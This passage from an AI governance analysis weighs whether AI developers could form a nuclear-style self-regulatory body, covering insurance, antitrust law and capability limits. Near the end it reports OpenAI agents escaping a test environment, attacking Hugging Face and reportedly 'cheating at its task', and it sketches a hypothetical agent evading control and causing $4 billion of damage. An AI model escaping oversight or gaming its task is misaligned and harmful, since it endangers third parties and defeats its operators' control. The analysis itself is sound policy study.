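Thomas responds to such proposals that Congress could in theory let an agency pay high salaries, take funding from industry and make rules quickly, but it never has, whereas it has repeatedly let self-regulatory organizations do so. ARI thinks the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory might be enough. The salary problem looks more manageable than Thomas suggests, because there are so few developers to examine that the government would not need to hire very many people.

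OpenAI favors a weaker government role. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require developers to have the most capable models tested before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

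Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, observes that the testing requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to do the tests. If CAISI could finish only six of ten evaluations on time, the other four models could be released without one. Khan also worries that Congress could cancel state laws quickly while the tests meant to replace them may take years to develop, leaving neither in place in the meantime. Khan contrasts this approach with Anthropic's framework of the same month, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

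What happened at Peach Bottom is a reason to prefer Anthropic's version, since years of accurate findings led to little change there until the NRC shut the plant down. OpenAI's evaluator could make similar findings but would have no power to order a shutdown.

### Limiting how capable models become

Neither FINRA nor the institute limits how powerful its members' products may become. AI companies could in principle agree on such limits and raise each one only when their safeguards were ready. In its blueprint, OpenAI says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but it does not propose limits on capability. It asks CAISI to find ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Khan noted in June that there was no agreed way to do this.

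A limit would also need a unit. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for four successive words, their geometric mean would be 1/4 (the fourth root of their product, 1/256) and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor that no company's model could go below until everyone had agreed that the safeguards were ready.

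The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and tends to improve smoothly as models get larger. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release of perplexity figures for its models over time "an excellent sign".

Perplexity would be a poor limit on its own, though. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

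Scram counts and capacity factors had a similar weakness, and still looked fine at Davis-Besse while acid corroded the reactor head. Using several measures together would make them harder to game but also harder to agree on. Whichever measures the AI companies chose, someone outside the companies would have to collect the data.

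## Could AI developers form such a body after a serious incident?

Two papers closely examine what AI developers could borrow from the nuclear industry. One favors voluntary industry groups, and the other proposes compulsory insurance to push developers to police one another.

### Voluntary groups or compulsory insurance

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study aviation and nuclear power, where they think industry groups were key to improving safety. They draw four lessons from each industry and make five recommendations to AI industry groups and two to national regulators. They argue that AI companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks, and that voluntary initiatives can use both without overburdening the companies.

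They were thinking particularly of the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), the government dismantled and repurposed the safety institute in less than two years. The same report warns that industry-funded bodies tend toward consensus, which would be a serious fault in an organization that has to tell members their work is bad.

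Trout doubts that developers will organize themselves without outside pressure. Trout wrote the paper while at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that develops the standards, audits and risk models insurers need to cover AI. The company did not fund the research, but it could gain a lot of business if governments made AI insurance compulsory.

Trout gives two reasons why developers need to check each other. One is free-riding, because an "AI Three Mile Island" at one careless company would hurt the whole industry. The other is that even companies that care only about the public good can misjudge whether a model is safe. Suppose six developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them releases it. Adding more well-meaning developers raises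 that chance unless they compare their assessments first.

Trout's solution is to require the few most advanced developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to be strict.

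After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few would cover a developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Developers would then have a strong reason to create a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If they could not agree on one, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would charge more. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, set conditions for all of them and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund for its rivals' benefit.

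This plan reverses the nuclear sequence, in which the institute came before the insurance requirement. A conventional insurer already covered the operators' liability to the public in 1979, and the accident happened anyway. Trout concedes that this supports the skeptics, but suggests that mutuals are better at preventing accidents than insurers with outside shareholders. One accident is weak evidence for that, though it may be true.

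Pricing the insurance would also be hard. Schwarcz and Wolff, to whom Trout responds, argue that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a similar problem with businesses that use AI, since insurers cannot see which models a business runs or whether its safety controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls.

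Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks certain protections, without calculating how much each one reduces the risk. Even a crude premium based on size would make a company pay something for the risks of growing. But it would not reward the more careful of two equally large companies, whereas NEIL gives discounts to highly rated plants.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

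Some researchers think AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and lists the main objections. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. Stewart notes that AI is digital and hard to detect. Sepasspour says it is developing quickly and unpredictably, and Boudreaux and colleagues note that people disagree about its risks.

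Many of these objections concern nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them, so they matter less when comparing electric utilities with AI companies, but the last two still apply. By 1980 nobody in the nuclear industry disputed that a core could melt, and a reactor that inspectors visited one year had changed little by the next.

Hatz replies that differences can make a comparison useful, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Whether that helps in this case depends on which differences matter.

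### The utilities of 1979 and the developers of 2026

| Condition | Utilities in 1979 | Frontier developers in 2026 | Effect on an AI body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared reputation | Customers could not switch companies | Customers can switch to a rival | Unknown |
| Shared liability | Up to $5 million per reactor for each accident | None | Hinders |
| Joint insurer | One for plant damage, with NEIL on the way | None | Hinders |
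| Regulator able to close a facility | The NRC | No agency with that job | Hinders |
| Rivalry over products | Little | Intense | Hinders |
| Number and likeness of firms | About 64 companies with similar plants | About half a dozen with similar products | Mostly helps |
| Agreed measures of good operation | Scrams and capacity factors, which are easy to count | Disputed tests | Hinders |
| Common professional background | Many people trained in the nuclear navy | Shared research background, little experience running hazardous facilities | Helps somewhat |
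| Firms beyond reach | Foreign plants that sold no power to American customers | Foreign and open-weight developers that compete for the same customers | Hinders |

Some conditions matter much more than others, and some matter more for founding a body than for keeping it going, so counting the rows would be misleading.

Reputation was probably the utilities' best reason to cooperate, and it is the hardest condition to judge for AI. Suppose an accident at one AI developer costs each of its rivals $5 billion in delays and new rules, but each rival also gains $3 billion from customers who leave the company at fault. Each rival then loses $2 billion overall, so it has only 40% as much financial reason to prevent the accident as a utility that faced the same $5 billion cost but could not gain its neighbor's customers. If the delays and new rules cost each rival less than $3 billion, the rivals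 would profit from the accident.

A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide bad news. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

The lack of shared liability would matter less when AI developers were forming the body than it would later, since retrospective premiums did little to bring the utilities together in 1979. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed making developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were negligent, and requiring them to carry insurance. Each developer would then pay for its own accidents, and for other developers' accidents only if they shared an insurer.

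In 2025 Trout judged that a $20 billion claim would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon but might well bankrupt a startup, possibly Anthropic. A company that cannot pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this has become less of a worry for Anthropic, which has since had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Trout did not think inability to pay was the industry's main problem.

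The lack of a regulator is a more serious problem, because peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for similar government power over AI. The White House has already used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model, so developers do have reason to fear government intervention. But improvised intervention is a poor substitute for a regulator, because a company cannot tell what would trigger it or how to avoid it.

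Rivalry may be the biggest obstacle. In the earlier invented example, a utility saved $10 million a year with its shortcut. If a new AI model brings in $500 million a month, a developer that skips a month of testing gains up to 50 times that yearly saving, so it has a much stronger incentive to cut corners. Hatz cites modeling by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety work can raise the risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner.

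The small number of AI developers makes a deal easier, since a few chief executives can negotiate it directly. Their systems are also similar enough that a weakness in one could easily exist in another. But having so few developers makes inspections harder. The institute can borrow inspectors from dozens of operators, most of which have never competed with the plant being inspected. With six AI developers, every borrowed inspector would come from one of five direct rivals, so a body might have to rely more on permanent staff.

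*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) adds that developers often test for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which does not show that a system is safe or reliable. These problems make inspection harder, but less than they might seem to. The institute learned most about Peach Bottom by watching people work. Inspectors at an AI company could check who can switch off a monitor, how quickly staff respond to an alarm, and whether they fixed the last problem, even if nobody agrees how to score the model.

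AI developers could probably staff a joint body with people who trust each other, because researchers at rival companies have a lot in common. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement asking the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it. But few AI researchers have spent years inspecting dangerous facilities, as Wilkinson's navy colleagues had, so the body would also need to hire from fields such as aviation or nuclear power.

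Foreign nuclear plants were outside the institute too, and Chernobyl still damaged the American industry. AI developers have a worse version of this problem because a customer who dislikes a member's safeguards can switch to a non-member's model. Open-weight models add another difficulty, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can run it and no inspector can recall it.

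### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Roughly, the risk to AI developers depends on what they do together:

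| Joint activity | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Warning each other about a security flaw | Low |
| Writing common safety tests | Low, unless members use the tests to keep out a competitor |
| Inspecting each other | Moderate, because inspectors could learn about unreleased products |
| Making a failing member lose its insurance | Higher, because it can look like a boycott |
| Agreeing to delay models or limit what they can do | Highest, because it can look like a limit on output |

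Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Four years later it held the mechanical engineers' society liable because people had used the society's boiler safety code to hurt a competitor. William Lee had cited the same society's pressure vessel code to the NRC as a model in 1980.

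The law gives companies that cooperate some protection from antitrust claims. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to the actual harm they cause, instead of three times that amount. Congress later gave similar protection to organizations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and they can lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors.

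On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favorably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

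Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

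The suit looks fairly weak on that evidence. Chief executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and a court will require more than similar behavior. But the companies must still pay lawyers and might have to hand over internal messages, so even a weak suit could make them cautious about meeting after an accident.

Congress may not help AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower bill in July, which would protect developers only when they share information about threats. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. They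 generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggests ways to structure safety talks without one. Developers could still get advance guidance from the Justice Department.

Guidance would probably be enough for a body like the institute, which shares lessons and inspects its members but has never asked them to produce less electricity. Members could keep prices and release plans out of their discussions and have permanent staff handle the most sensitive material. But guidance leaves a serious gap because it only tells companies what the government will do, and doesn't prevent suits by private customers like the one filed in September. If developers want to delay models together or cut off a member's insurance, they would be much safer with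 a statute or a government agency that approves the rules.

### The nearest real case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The breach was serious, but the immediate damage was limited.

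Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and a link to a separate investigation by METR. OpenAI's agents escaped again in September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security improvements made after the first escape were insufficient.

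More than four months after the July disclosure, AI developers have let in embedded evaluators and signed the White House accord, but they have not created a body to inspect one another. The utilities agreed to create theirs within six months of Three Mile Island. This is some evidence that AI developers would not form such a body after a serious incident, but the fairer comparison may be the 1977 accident at Davis-Besse, which did little damage and did not lead the utilities to create one.

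### A hypothetical accident and the nine months after it

Suppose an AI agent at one company, Developer A, escapes its operators' control and runs for five days on computers they cannot reach. It shuts down several hospitals' record systems, disrupts payments and does $4 billion of damage before engineers stop it. Five other companies train similar models. This scenario shows where the developers could get stuck if they tried to form a self-regulatory body in nine months, about the time between the Three Mile Island accident and the institute's opening.

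In the first month after an incident, someone would have to bring the companies together. The Frontier Model Forum could call its members' security staff the same day, because its members have already agreed to share warnings. But xAI had not joined the forum by April 2026, and the forum cannot order anyone to attend. The White House task force that oversees the September accord could summon the chief executives of all the companies that signed, including the owner of xAI. It would probably be best for the White House to call the meeting and the forum to do the staff work. In 1979 the utilities' trade association did both, but few people doubted then that the NRC would act if the industry did not.

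In the second and third months, the other five developers would need to know how the agent got out, which alarms failed, how long people took to respond, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They would not need the model's weights. Explaining why the agent behaved as it did would be harder, because a good explanation could reveal how Developer A trains its models. Developer A's lawyers would also tell it to say as little as possible, since hospitals and banks would be suing.

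An outside investigator could read everything, including confidential material, and publish only the conclusions, much as METR did for OpenAI. The Technology Policy Institute suggests an independent body for this kind of work, so that everyone has the same facts after an incident. Choosing the investigator before an accident would help, because nobody would yet know whose secrets were at stake.

In the fourth to sixth months, the companies would have to agree on a charter. Funding would be the easiest part to settle. The institute's first annual budget of $11 million is worth about $44 million today, or a little over $7 million for each of six companies. It would take much longer to decide who may enter a rival's offices, who sees the findings and what happens to a company that ignores them.

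Talks to form such a body could stall for several reasons. Antitrust lawyers could insist on reviewing every agenda. One company could refuse to join unless the body exempted its newest model. If Congress were considering a compulsory regulator, some companies might wait to see the law before paying for a voluntary body, while others would hurry to set one up, hoping to prevent the law.

In the seventh to ninth months, if all went well, the body would have a president, some borrowed staff and perhaps one trial inspection. That would be respectable, since the institute had finished only one trial evaluation almost a year after the accident. But the developers would have released several new models by then, and public attention would be fading. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years after 1944, when the atomic bomb briefly led governments to seriously consider very ambitious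 plans for controlling it. Most of those plans failed once that period had passed.

The path would look quite different if people disagreed about the cause, as they already do about the July incident. Headlines said OpenAI's agent had gone rogue, but the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward said "It's not gone rogue" and that it had cheated at its task (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). In the hypothetical case, Developer A might blame a contractor who set up the test badly, while its critics blamed the way it trained the model. The other five developers could decide they had nothing to fix if the contractor was at fault, but they might share the problem if the training was.

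A long dispute would probably leave the companies with a smaller body that collects incident reports and investigates accidents. All of them could support such a body without admitting that their own models were dangerous. It could later grow into an inspectorate, but it might just as easily stay small.

If the public blamed only Developer A, its rivals would be strongly tempted to distance themselves from it, advertise their own safeguards and take its customers. Developer A might then be the only company to accept tough inspections, which it would do to stay in business. The government could change this by announcing that any new rules would apply to all six developers, as the NRC's rules did to all operators after Three Mile Island.

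### Would it form, and would it last?

The best argument for expecting such a body is that AI developers have already done some of the work. Several of their leaders say publicly that they want to coordinate, and embedded evaluators have shown that outsiders can work inside a developer without giving away its secrets. The utilities had done much less to prepare by March 1979. There are also few companies to persuade, and they can easily afford the cost. The utilities founded their institute before it was linked to insurance, so AI developers could start without that link and add it later, perhaps through a requirement like Trout's.

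Skeptics can reply that companies give up little by publicly supporting safety. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, so a slowdown would hurt it less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up. The September accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, which suggests that the companies were reluctant to be inspected by each other. Supporters can fairly answer that nothing has yet frightened the AI industry as much as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island frightened the utilities.

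The strongest reason for doubt is that developers might ignore or leave such a body after forming it. A utility gave up very little by staying in the institute, because it could not have taken its neighbor's customers by cutting corners. An AI developer might think that a few months' lead will decide who dominates the industry, and would be most tempted to ignore the inspectors just when its newest model was most powerful. If it left, the others might feel they had to follow. History is not very encouraging either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that such efforts are rare, though mostly because powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses are rare too.

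The institute kept all its members when they became competitors in the late 1990s, but by then they already depended on it for insurance and training, and it still had the NRC to back it up. An AI body would face fierce competition from its first day without either of those supports.

A serious accident would probably lead AI developers to form a body that shares warnings and investigates incidents, because this would require little of them and the forum already does part of it. They are much less likely to form one that inspects its members, grades them and keeps them from leaving, unless the government threatens something worse. The institute has always had the NRC behind it too, so if government pressure means a body is no longer self-regulation, as skeptics would say, the institute does not really qualify either.
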